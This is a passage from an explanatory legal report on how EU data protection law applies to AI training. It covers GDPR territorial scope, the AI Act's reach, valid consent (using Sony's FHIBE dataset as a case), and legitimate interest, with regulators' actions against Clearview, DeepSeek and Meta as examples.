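The ruling does not bind EU courts, and it may be overturned in Britain. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have given judgment yet. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group Privacy International told the judges they must dismiss the appeal if they find that Clearview itself monitors people. The judges would then not need to decide whether a supplier can fall within the law through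 its clients' monitoring, the part of the ruling that matters most to AI developers who sell to businesses.

### When the customers are businesses

Article 3(2)(a) covers offers to data subjects, which do not include companies such as banks. A developer that sells only to companies can therefore argue that it offers nothing to any individual in the EU. The EDPB gives this argument some support, because it looks for conduct by the controller that shows an intention to offer something to an individual there. It also notes, in another context, that offering a processing service to a company is not an offer to data subjects.

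However, the article does not specify who has to make the offer. If processing can relate to another company's monitoring, as the Upper Tribunal held, it could also relate to another company's offer. On this reading, a developer that trains a model for a European bank's loan service is within scope because the bank offers loans to people. The CJEU has not adopted this reading, which would extend the GDPR to many suppliers that never deal with the public.

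Whether the GDPR covers training on the house-photo dataset depends mostly on facts about the company, not the photographs. If the company has a sales office in Frankfurt, *Google Spain* gives a regulator a good argument that it does. If the company has no presence in the EU and sells only to lenders, it has a stronger case that the GDPR does not apply. The lenders offer loans to people but never search the training photographs, so their connection to the dataset is looser than that of Clearview's clients to its database. Photographing a street once would also be an unusual form of behavioural monitoring. The 1995 directive could apply to a foreign company because it used equipment in the EU, such as a camera, but Article 3 contains no such test. A permanent local camera crew might still amount to an establishment. If the company launched a German-language app that valued homes for their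 owners in euros, it would be offering a service to people in the EU, which would again raise the question of whether the GDPR covers the earlier training.

The lenders cannot use any of these arguments, since they are in France and Germany. If they send applicants' photographs to the company's American servers for an estimate, the GDPR requires a contract that binds the company as their processor. They also have a reason to ask about the model's training, because regulators can act against businesses that fail to assess whether a developer trained a model unlawfully (Alston Privacy, 2026).

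### What regulators have enforced

Clearview is the best example of what happens when a foreign company does not cooperate. In May 2021 privacy groups filed complaints against the company in several countries, as Euronews reported in *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021). The table lists the main decisions in the EU by the month each became public.

| Authority | Date | Decision |
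|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | Delete the mathematical template of one complainant's face |
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million fine, deletion order and ban on further collection |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million fine, deletion order and ban |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine and deletion order |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million more for failing to comply |
| Austria | May 2023 | Delete the complainant's data, no fine |
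| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million fine, and up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

These sums total €95.7 million, excluding the conditional Dutch penalties. Clearview does not appear to have paid any of it. The company said it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable, and in October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, describes the case as a test of Europe's GDPR enforcement tools that is going badly so far.

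By contrast, the British fine is unpaid because Clearview is contesting it. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which must still decide whether the Commissioner's findings and the fine were justified, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

A company can have unpaid fines and still be within a regulator's reach. Ireland's regulator has fined companies about €4.5 billion, of which they had paid barely €20 million by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026). Those fines become payable only once a court confirms them, and many of the companies have large operations in Ireland, so the state can collect if they lose in court. Clearview, by contrast, has no known assets in the EU to seize, and a European regulator cannot count on an American court to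 collect an administrative fine for it.

Regulators have had more success with EU organisations that deal with a foreign company than with the company itself. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor under the country's law on police data for using Clearview.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, presented a similar problem, except that it had users in Europe. The Garante asked what personal data it collected, where it stored them and how it had trained its models. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

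In May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps, stop sending users' data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove them. Neither the Italian order nor the German report came with a fine. Both put pressure on DeepSeek's access to European users, which would not work against a company with no European customers.

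In May 2025 Italy's Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It also said it had opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model.

### Representatives, authorities and transfers

A developer that falls within Article 3(2) must appoint a representative in the EU, in writing, under Article 27. The representative must be in a member state where some of the data subjects are, and the developer must name the representative in the information it gives data subjects. A law firm or a specialist company can fill the role. The requirement does not apply to public bodies, or to occasional processing that is unlikely to put people at risk and does not involve sensitive data on a large scale. Web scraping that is part of a developer's ordinary business would hardly count as occasional.

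Regulators can send orders and fines to the developer's EU representative, but according to the EDPB, they cannot make the representative pay for the developer's violations. The representative is directly liable only for its own duties, such as keeping a record of processing and giving regulators information.

Appointing a representative does not create an establishment, so the developer does not get a lead authority. A company whose main establishment is in Ireland deals chiefly with the Irish regulator on cross-border matters, under the "one-stop shop" system. If a company has no establishment in the EU, each national authority can act against it separately, which is why Clearview received several fines for the same database. OpenAI had no lead authority until February 2024, when its Irish company became its European establishment. Avoiding separate action by each authority is a good reason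 for a developer with many European users to open an office there, even though the office brings it within Article 3(1).

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. A transfer must rely on a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, on safeguards such as standard contract clauses, or on a narrow exception. The Commission's 2023 decision on the United States covers only companies that certify under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

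Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer requires an exporter that is subject to the GDPR and passes personal data to a separate importer abroad. People who type their own details into a foreign website are not exporters. A developer in Texas that copies pages directly from European websites probably does not receive a transfer, and the CJEU held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that putting personal data on a web page did not in itself transfer them to other countries. But if a Polish company scrapes the pages and sends them to the Texas developer, that is a transfer. So the transfer rules may apply to a project only because a European company collects the data. They can also apply when a foreign developer passes data to its processors. The Berlin commissioner objected that DeepSeek sent German users' data to processors in China without showing that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's.

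### The separate reach of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems and models largely as products, so its scope depends on what reaches the European market. Under Article 2, it applies to providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. It also applies to providers and users of AI systems outside the EU if the output is used in the Union. The company with the house model would therefore fall within the AI Act even if it kept the model in the United States and sent only valuations to its French and German customers, regardless of how the argument about Article 3 of the GDPR was resolved.

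The AI Act also deals with training abroad more directly than the GDPR does, though only for copyright. Under Recital 106, providers of general-purpose models on the EU market should have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, regardless of where the training took place. The GDPR has no equivalent sentence. A developer could cite the contrast as evidence that EU lawmakers say so explicitly when they want a later sale in the EU to bring earlier training abroad under EU rules, although a recital in a 2024 law is weak evidence of what the GDPR, adopted in 2016, means.

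Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. In the Commission's July 2025 template, providers are asked to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. The house model does one narrow task, so this duty would not apply to it.

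Publishing the summary does not make the training lawful under the GDPR. Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and under Recital 63 the Act does not provide a legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so. A developer also cannot rely on the GDPR's lawful basis for legal obligations, because the AI Act requires it to describe its training data, not to collect them. The summary may make a complaint easier, since someone who sees that it lists a forum they used has a reason to ask the developer what it did with their posts.

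## When consent is needed and what makes it valid

Consent is one of six lawful bases under the GDPR, so a developer who can rely on another one does not have to ask for it. Even consent from everyone in a dataset is not enough to make the dataset lawful. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) point out that a controller with valid consent must still process data fairly and may not collect data it doesn't need.

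Asking for consent when it isn't needed can also mislead people. The EDPB considers consent appropriate only if people have a real choice, and they don't have one if the company processes their data under another legal basis after they refuse.

### When a training project needs consent

A developer needs consent if no other legal basis applies. The contract basis rarely covers training, because the EDPB reads "necessary" strictly. A photo-printing service, for example, needs to use a customer's pictures to print them, but it doesn't need to train a model on them to do so. For most private developers, that leaves legitimate interest, which depends on a balancing test. A developer that wants pictures of strangers' bedrooms might well fail that test and would then need their consent.

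Explicit consent is one of the exceptions to Article 9's ban on processing special categories of data. If no other exception applies, using such data lawfully requires explicit consent. Article 9 also lets the EU or a member state rule out consent as an exception for certain uses.

Other laws sometimes require consent even when the GDPR would allow another legal basis. The ePrivacy Directive (2002) generally requires it before anyone stores information on a user's phone or computer, or reads information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A photo-editing app can open the picture a user wants to crop, but it needs consent to copy the rest of her gallery for training. The EDPB applies the GDPR's conditions for valid consent here too.

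The Digital Markets Act (2022) covers the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to combine personal data from one of its core services with data from its other services, and cannot rely on legitimate interest. A gatekeeper would need a user's consent, for example, to link her searches to the videos she watches and train a model on both. It is less clear whether a gatekeeper "combines" data when it puts posts from two services into one training set without matching them by user.

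### The conditions, one at a time

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person can withdraw that consent. Consent that fails any of the four conditions in the definition is invalid, and the processing is then unlawful unless it has another legal basis.

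Consent must be **freely given**, which means that a person can refuse without adverse consequences. Employees seldom can, so the EDPB accepts their consent only in exceptional cases. Suppose a warehouse asks its packers to wear cameras to collect footage for training a robot. Their consent would probably be invalid even if all of them signed, because they may fear for their jobs. In the EDPB's example of valid consent, a film crew works in an office, and staff who don't want to appear in the background get equivalent desks elsewhere. The warehouse would likewise have to offer equivalent work off camera, with no effect on pay or prospects.

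A company also puts pressure on people if it makes a service conditional on consent to something the service doesn't need. If a photo editor works only for users who allow training on their pictures, their consent would not be valid. The company could offer a genuinely equivalent version without training, but it could not count a competitor's app as the alternative.

It is harder to judge whether consent is free when volunteers are paid. The EDPB allows some incentives if the controller can show that consent was still free, but it also says that personal data processed on the basis of consent must not be what a person gives in exchange under a contract. A builder can reduce this conflict by paying volunteers for the time they spend taking photographs and letting them keep the money if they later withdraw. Demanding the fee back makes withdrawal costly, which suggests that the consent was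 never free.

Consent must be specific to a purpose, and one consent can cover several operations that serve that purpose. A volunteer does not have to agree separately to the storage, labelling and use of her photographs if all three are for training one model. But she must be able to accept one purpose and refuse another, such as the publication of the same photographs.

It is doubtful that "AI training" can be a single purpose. The guidelines don't discuss the phrase, but the EDPB treats "future research" and "improving users' experience" as usually too vague unless the controller adds detail. "AI training" is vague in the same way, because it names a technique but leaves open whether the model will value houses or recognise faces. "To train a model that estimates the value of homes from photographs" is much safer. Developers of general-purpose models will find it difficult to be this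 specific, because they cannot list what people will do with the model.

Scientific researchers often can't state their exact purpose in advance, so Recital 33 allows people to consent to an area of research if the project follows recognised ethical standards. For example, a university could ask for scans "for research on detecting lung disease". A company that wants the same scans for any product it may think of later could not rely on that recital.

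For consent to be **informed**, the EDPB says people must be told at least the controller's identity, the purpose of each operation, the type of data and their right to withdraw. Where relevant, they must also be told about automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries without adequate protection. If other controllers intend to rely on the same consent, the request must name them too. A voice-recording project can meet this standard by naming the developer and describing the speech model on one page in plain language, but not by mentioning only "our partners" and describing the model on page nine of its terms.

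A small omission from a notice does not necessarily invalidate consent. In one of the EDPB's examples, consent is valid even though the company left its data protection officer's contact details out of the first layer of its notice.

Consent must be **unambiguous**, which means people must do something that clearly expresses agreement. Ticking an empty box beside "I consent to the use of my recordings to train this speech model" counts. An unusual gesture, such as turning a phone in a figure of eight, can also count if the request makes clear what it means. Scrolling down a page or accepting general terms and conditions does not count. In October 2019 the CJEU held in *Planet49* that a pre-ticked box does not count, and Germany's Federal Supreme Court applied that ruling to advertising cookies in May 2020, according to the National Law Review's *EDPB Issues Updated Consent Guidelines While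 German Federal Supreme Court Follows*.

Explicit consent for sensitive data requires an express statement, such as a signed form or an emailed "I agree" that the person then confirms with a code. The EDPB does not accept "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" as explicit consent, because a person can understand that their data will be processed without agreeing to it.

To prove valid consent, the controller has to show who agreed, when and how, and what they read first. A dated form stored with the version of the information sheet that the person read is good evidence, but a spreadsheet column that reads "consent: yes" for every row is not. The controller should keep no more data than the proof requires.

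To prove consent for a particular photograph, and to find the photograph if the person withdraws consent, the builder needs a link between the person and the file. As long as the builder keeps that link, the photographs are, from its perspective, at best pseudonymised rather than anonymous.

Article 7(3) requires the controller to tell people about the right to withdraw before they consent, and to make withdrawing as easy as consenting. A builder that collects consent with one click but accepts withdrawals only by registered post breaks this rule, while a link in the volunteer's account would satisfy it. Withdrawing must also not leave the person worse off. The EDPB describes an app that asks for motion data it does not need and works less well after a user withdraws consent. In the EDPB's view, her consent was never valid, so the company must delete all the motion data it collected this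 way.

### Children, bystanders and other residents

Article 8 covers consent to online services offered directly to children. Children can consent for themselves from the age of 16, which member states may lower to 13. Below that age, a parent or guardian must give or authorise the consent, and the service must make reasonable efforts to check that they did. A drawing app for ten-year-olds that relies on consent to train a model on their pictures therefore needs a parent or guardian to give or authorise it. Article 8 does not apply to a photographer who visits a family at home. In that case, national law decides whether a child can consent alone.

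The person who takes or uploads a photograph can consent only for herself. If two strangers are sitting behind her in a café, the dataset builder also needs their consent or another legal basis for using their data. The builder can avoid most of this problem by asking volunteers to photograph empty scenes. Removing strangers from the images later also helps, but the volunteer's consent does not cover having collected the strangers' data in the first place.

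Pictures of homes are more difficult because rooms contain traces of the people who live in them. An owner who lets out her flat cannot consent to pictures of the tenant's belongings. A cautious dataset builder would ask every adult in the household to agree, apply the rules on children to any children living there, and accept only pictures of rooms that the household has cleared of personal things. Getting everyone's agreement is hardly realistic for a picture of the front of a block of forty flats.

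### Ethics consent, licences and releases

Dataset documentation often describes pictures as "consented" or "licensed" without specifying who agreed to what. Four kinds of permission are easy to confuse.

| Permission | Who gives it | What it allows | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR consent | Each person the data relate to | Use of personal data for a stated purpose | At any time |
| Research-ethics consent | Each participant | Taking part in a study | Normally at any time, under the study's rules |
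| Copyright licence | The copyright owner, often the photographer | Copying and using the picture as a work | Depends on the licence |
| Model release | The person pictured | Publishing their likeness | Depends on the contract and national law |

A university may need ethics consent from volunteers and still process their data under another lawful basis, such as a task in the public interest. If a volunteer leaves the study, the university must decide separately what happens to the data already collected. A photographer who publishes street portraits under an open licence lets others copy her work, but her licence is not consent from the people in the portraits. A model release is signed by the person in the picture, but a release "for any purpose, forever" is not valid GDPR consent because it is not specific and cannot be withdrawn.

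One document can combine several of these permissions, but Article 7(2) requires the controller to make the request for data consent clearly distinguishable from the rest.

### Why consent fails for scraping

The EDPB concludes in its draft guidelines on scraping that consent would "most probably" not be an applicable legal basis. A scraper usually cannot identify everyone whose data it copies, let alone ask them. Some of these people do not know that their data are online, for example because a friend or former employer posted them. Consent must also come before the processing, but a scraper usually finds out whose data it has only after copying them.

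The EDPB rejects the argument, sometimes made by developers, that people who post publicly have accepted that others will use their posts. Someone who answers a question on a gardening forum wants other gardeners to read the answer but has expressed no wish about its use in training a model.

The EDPB also states that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. Silence does not meet the requirement of a clear affirmative act, and the site's operator, who controls the file, cannot consent for the people who post there. The operator may have no robots.txt file because it never thought about scraping.

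### A dataset built on consent

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) shows how much work consent takes. Sony AI released it in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. The dataset contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 jurisdictions, according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*. Developers use it to test whether image models work equally well for different groups of people. Its terms of use forbid training on it, except to build tools that detect or reduce bias. FHIBE is therefore good evidence that a company can collect pictures of people with their consent, but weak evidence that it could collect enough to train a large model.

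Four outside firms recruited the participants, as Hutiri and Hoag explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025). Participants had to be adults, and Sony excluded vulnerable adults as well as residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states. All the documents were in English, so participants took a short language test, which was a weak check on whether they could follow a consent form. They had two attempts to answer two of its three multiple-choice questions correctly.

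The invitation had to state the project's goal, the range of pay and the fact that Sony would publish the pictures with demographic details. It also had to warn of risks such as deepfakes and catfishing, where someone uses another person's pictures to pose as them online. Participants then signed an electronic form and received a copy. By signing, they agreed to the sharing of images of their faces, bodies and surroundings, to the stated uses, and to transfers to the United States and other countries where data protection may be weaker. An independent ethics board approved the project before collection began.

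Participants earned at least the local minimum wage. Sony also let them skip some sensitive questions, such as those on disability and pregnancy, and it publishes those answers only as totals.

Sony required consent from everyone who was identifiable in a picture and removed everyone else by inpainting, which replaces part of an image with invented background. It considered this more protective than blurring, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025). It also removed personal details that pictures of homes can reveal, including house numbers, post, prescriptions and lit screens, and replaced exact coordinates with the city and country. But Hutiri and Hoag note that Sony has kept the raw data privately. If those files still show the bystanders, Sony needs a legal basis other than consent to keep them.

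A participant can withdraw by email or through the website. She can ask Sony to delete all or only some of her data, and she keeps her pay either way. Sony checks her identity and aims to act within 30 days. It then replaces the affected images, publishes a new version of the dataset and asks all registered users by email to delete the old one.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, or roughly $30 per image in the final dataset. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000, and neither figure includes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $30 an image, a collection the size of CommonPool, with its 12.8 billion items, would cost over $380 billion. A larger project would surely pay less per image, but the price would have to be several thousand times lower for a collection that size to be feasible.

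Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that they cannot guarantee anonymity, since the pictures show people's faces, and that older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented in the dataset. Some participants may also have submitted pictures copied from the web, in which case the wrong person signed the consent form. Sony used reverse image search to catch such pictures, but it is not fully reliable. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) that including children would have made the dataset more useful and diverse, but that their privacy and rights made it too complicated. She also says that collecting data this way at a larger scale needs more research, and hopes that developers will learn to train models on smaller datasets.

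Any public dataset that relies on consent has another weakness. Participants knew that Sony would share their pictures, but they could not know with whom. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller that wants to rely on someone else's consent request must be named in it. A European company that downloads FHIBE will therefore probably need its own lawful basis.

### What withdrawal does

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a builder trains a model in March on valid consent and a participant withdraws in June, the March training remains lawful, but from June the builder may not use her photographs for another training run.

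The builder must also erase her data from the stored dataset, including backups, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Switching to legitimate interest after she withdraws consent would defeat the purpose of asking her, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that she never had a real choice. Article 17(3) makes an exception for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, but removing one person's pictures from a large dataset will rarely have that effect.

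Erasure is hardest to ensure for copies that other people hold. Article 19 requires the builder to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the builder has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires only "reasonable steps" to inform other controllers that the person wants them to delete their copies. A builder that offers anonymous downloads will not know whom to tell. Sony registers its users for this reason, although it does not monitor what they do with the files.

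Sony has since made a much larger recall. It moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony's *Website Terms of Use*, last updated on 8 October 2026, state that it has ended the licences of everyone who downloaded the dataset from its own site and that they must delete all their copies. They can get the dataset again through Mozilla under new terms, but whether they delete the old files is mostly up to them. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) similarly notes that the platform's tailored licences are easier to write than to enforce.

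FHIBE's participants agreed that withdrawing consent would not affect software or publications already derived from their data, including models built by others. The clause accurately reflects what Sony can do, but whether a trained model still contains personal data is a separate legal question. Participants also can't sign away their rights against companies they have never heard of.

### A consent form for the house-photo dataset

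If the company behind the house-photo dataset wanted to collect new pictures from European volunteers, its form would need roughly the following elements:

- **Who is asking:** the company's name and contact details, and those of its EU representative if it must have one.
- **Purpose:** "We will use your photographs to train and test a model that estimates the value and condition of homes. We sell this model to lenders."
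- **Data:** the rooms and outside views to photograph, the date, the location, and the condition grade that a contractor will add.
- **Recipients:** the labelling contractor, and the name of any other company that intends to rely on this consent. Lenders receive the model but not the photographs.
- **Storage and transfer:** the date of deletion, the fact that the servers are in the United States, and the safeguards that apply there or the risks if there are none.
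- **Risks:** someone may recognise the home, or work out where it is from the picture.
- **Free choice:** "You will be paid for your time and will keep the money if you withdraw. Refusing has no effect on any loan, sale or tenancy."
- **Withdrawal:** a link and an email address, a promise to delete the photographs within 30 days and leave them out of later training, and a plain account of what happens to models the company has already trained.
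- **Other residents:** a separate form for each adult in the home, and instructions to keep people, letters, medicines and religious objects out of the picture.
- **Separate choices:** one empty box for training this model and another for publishing the photographs. If the company really needs pictures that reveal health or religion, it must ask for explicit consent to that as well.
- **Rights:** how to see, correct or delete the data, and how to complain to a supervisory authority.
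- **Declaration:** "I consent to the uses I have ticked", with a name, signature and date, and a copy for the volunteer.

A photographer's copyright licence belongs in a separate document, since the photographer may not live in the home.

The form would not cover the 200,000 European photographs the company already has, because consent is not retroactive and an estate agent's permission to copy a listing is not the residents' consent. Replacing them at FHIBE's price of about $30 a picture would cost about $6 million. Photographs of rooms and houses should be cheaper, since they need no pose or skin-tone labels, but the company would still have to find tens of thousands of willing households. To keep using its existing photographs, it needs a legal basis other than consent.

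## Training without consent on the basis of legitimate interest

A developer can rely on legitimate interest to use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions. It must be pursuing a legitimate interest, either its own or a third party's, it must need the personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest. If any condition fails, the processing is unlawful unless another legal basis applies.

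The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024*, adopted in their final version on 10 November 2026, contain the general rules on legitimate interest. The EDPB does not consider this basis a last resort, but it also holds that controllers should not choose it because it looks less demanding than other legal bases. Controllers must assess whether its conditions are met and document the result before the processing starts.

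For AI, the main text is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's regulator asked for it because the national authorities had no common position on AI models. The EDPB's draft guidelines on scraping apply the same conditions to data from the web.

### Stating the interest

An interest is the benefit someone hopes to get from the processing, and it is broader than the purpose. A bank's purpose may be to train a model that spots forged payslips, while its interest is to lose less money to fraud. The EDPB considers an interest legitimate if it is lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Its examples include developing a conversational assistant and detecting fraud.

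In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the CJEU held that a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest if it is not contrary to the law. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors for payment. A company could not, however, claim a legitimate interest in building a system that the AI Act prohibits.

The developer should write down what type of model it is building, what the model should do, and whether it plans to keep the model in-house, sell it or use it for research. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know all its eventual uses, so the EDPB recommends that it at least state the objective, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific. This is easy to do, but a vague answer hurts the developer later, because nobody can give much weight to a benefit that the developer has not described.

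PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes a Swedish case in which an online media firm stated in its cookie banner that it relied on legitimate interest to profile users and process their precise locations. The firm had taken this wording from a supplier. When the Swedish authority asked what the interest was, the firm could not say, and it had no evidence of a balancing test. A developer that buys a dataset and relies on the seller's assurance that it is "GDPR-compliant" risks the same failure.

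### Showing that the data are necessary

The developer must next show that the data will serve its interest, and that it could not reasonably serve that interest as effectively by less intrusive means. If a model trained without personal data would also serve the interest, the EDPB considers the personal data unnecessary. It also tells authorities to look closely at the volume of data.

The written record should therefore explain why the project needs personal data, why it needs so much, and which alternatives the developer considered. Test results are better evidence than assertions, so a developer could train small versions of its model on the full data, on data without names and on synthetic data, and record the scores. Narrow collection criteria also help, because a company would struggle to justify collecting data unrelated to its model's purpose, such as dating profiles for a model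 that summarises court judgments.

It is less clear how good an alternative has to be. Suppose a model gets 91% of its answers right when trained on forum posts and 90% when trained on text without personal data. Under the EDPB's wording, the developer can argue that the second method is not "just as effective". But the EDPB also quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who argued in *Huber* (2008) that an alternative only has to "perform adequately". On his view, 90% might well be enough. *Huber* concerned a German government register of foreign nationals, and an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, so it is far from settled that private developers must use an alternative that is only adequate.

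Removing one person's posts from a training set of billions of pages would make no measurable difference to the model, so no single person's posts are necessary to it. If the necessity condition applied to each person separately, almost no large model could meet it. The EDPB instead compares the total volume of data with the alternatives. This makes the condition workable, but it also means that someone who complains about the use of her own posts will rarely win on necessity alone.

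A company that knows the people in its data has more alternatives than a scraper. In the tennis case, the CJEU pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. A social network could do the same with its users, but a company that copies pages from thousands of unrelated websites could not.

### Weighing the interest against people's rights

In the balancing test, the developer weighs its interest against the effects on the people in the data. It should record who those people are, what could happen to them, how likely and how serious that is, and what it has done in response.

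Benefits count in the developer's favour, including benefits to the data subjects. Giving people better access to healthcare counts for more than making advertisements slightly more persuasive. It also helps if the data are innocuous, if people published them on purpose, and if the model is unlikely to reveal them.

On the other side of the balancing test, the EDPB gives more weight to private information, such as locations and finances, and to data about children. Scale also matters, because indiscriminate scraping may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, especially if a model could help identify anonymous writers. The EDPB also mentions deepfakes and the difficulty of deleting personal data from a model after training.

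For models that process personal data when deployed, the EDPB tells authorities to consider the people in the training data separately from those affected by the model's use. The two groups may face different harms, and safeguards for one may not help the other. For example, a model that screens job applicants may do little harm to the people whose old CVs it was trained on but seriously harm an applicant it wrongly rejects.

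A company can fail the balancing test even when it meets the first two conditions. The EDPB gives the example of a company that collects publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, and takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or prevent malicious reuse. The company cannot rely on legitimate interest, even though the recordings were public, because its product could let a stranger speak in someone else's voice.

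### What people can reasonably expect

Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, people's interests may prevail over the company's if they do not reasonably expect the processing. According to the EDPB, a company cannot assume that people expect AI training just because its privacy policy mentions it, though failing to inform them counts against the company.

The EDPB accepts that people may now be aware that others collect and reuse what they publish online, but not that they expect this for every purpose, by every company and for every type of data. As a rule of thumb, people are more likely to expect others to use data that they themselves have made visible to everyone, but this does not help much with data that someone else posted, such as a photograph uploaded by a former colleague.

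The barriers on a website also matter. The table shows how the draft guidelines treat common situations. An ai.txt file resembles robots.txt but concerns the use of content for AI.

| What the scraper finds | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|
| An open platform that allows scraping and tells users it may happen | Users can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape what they upload. |
| An open page with no statement about scraping | It depends on the type of site, who posted the data and who the person is. |
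| A refusal in robots.txt or ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA | People who know about it are less likely to expect scraping. The developer should also exclude the site to keep its data to a minimum. |
| Those barriers, plus a statement that the platform forbids AI training | Users cannot reasonably expect AI developers to scrape their data. |
| A login | The data are not freely accessible, and leaving them out is a safeguard. |
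| Extra data that ordinary visitors do not see, such as timestamps from a technical interface | People may not know that the data are accessible, so leaving them out is also a safeguard. |

A robots.txt file does not automatically determine whether users expect scraping, because the EDPB ties the file's effect on expectations to whether people know about it, and few forum users have ever looked at their forum's file. A clear statement in the terms shown to users is much stronger evidence of what they expect. But the EDPB also tells developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, so a developer that ignores the file has a problem even if no user knew about it.

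Old posts raise the question of when a person must have had the expectation. Recital 47 refers to what a person can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". If a developer scraped a 2009 blog post in 2026, the developer can argue that collection took place in 2026, when most people had heard of AI training. The blogger can reply that she had no warning of AI training when she decided what to reveal, and may have forgotten that the blog exists. The EDPB gives her some support, because it considers whether people are actually aware that their data are online.

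### Safeguards that change the result

If the interests of the people whose data is used override the developer's, the developer can add safeguards and assess the balance again. The EDPB calls these mitigating measures and counts only those that go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so keeping servers secure does not count.

Its suggestions for training data include:

- waiting for a reasonable time between collecting the data and using them, so that people can act first
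- offering an unconditional opt-out before training begins
- replacing names and email addresses with invented ones
- leaving out publications that could expose someone to abuse or violence
- limiting the collection to certain dates
- publishing more about the sources and selection criteria than the law demands.

It is not always clear whether a measure is a legal duty or an additional safeguard. In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt among the measures that may count as mitigation for scraping. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB says that to comply with data minimisation, which is compulsory, developers should exclude sites that refuse scraping. If that stays in the final version, a developer that obeys robots.txt will mostly be doing what the law already requires, and will need other measures to strengthen its case in the balancing test.

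The draft gives one example of a project that would generally pass. A company trains a text generator only on freely accessible sources where people have manifestly made the content public. It leaves out copyrighted works whose owners have objected to text and data mining. It also limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy.

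The example is useful to developers because it confirms that scraping for a general text model can be lawful without consent, but it covers fewer cases than it appears to. Much of the information about people on the web was posted by others, such as local newspapers, sports clubs and relatives. A developer who scrapes a club's results page cannot assume that each runner manifestly made her finishing time public. Most large crawls would therefore fall outside the example, and their developers would have to argue the balance of interests on the facts of their own case.

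### The dispute over Meta's training

In 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told European users that it would train AI models on their public posts on the basis of legitimate interest. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints. Kelly and O'Shea recount that Meta paused the plan in June after discussions with Ireland's regulator. The regulator requested the EDPB's opinion that September.

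In April 2025, Meta presented a revised plan to train on adults' public posts and comments, along with people's conversations with its AI assistant, from 27 May. Ireland's regulator said on 21 May that Meta had responded to its recommendations by improving its notices, giving users more time and making its objection form easier to use. The regulator asked Meta to report on how well the measures worked, and did not try to stop the training.

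noyb had sent Meta a formal demand to stop a week earlier. It argued that Meta should ask for consent, which is feasible for a company that can show a message to every user. It pointed out that the CJEU had refused in 2023 to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising, and found it hard to see why training AI should be easier to justify. noyb also argued that Meta could not honour people's rights once it had released a model for anyone to download, because it could not recall the copies.

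On 23 May 2025 the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia an urgent injunction against Meta. The court accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose and that Meta could not achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means, because the training required large amounts of data that Meta could not fully anonymise.

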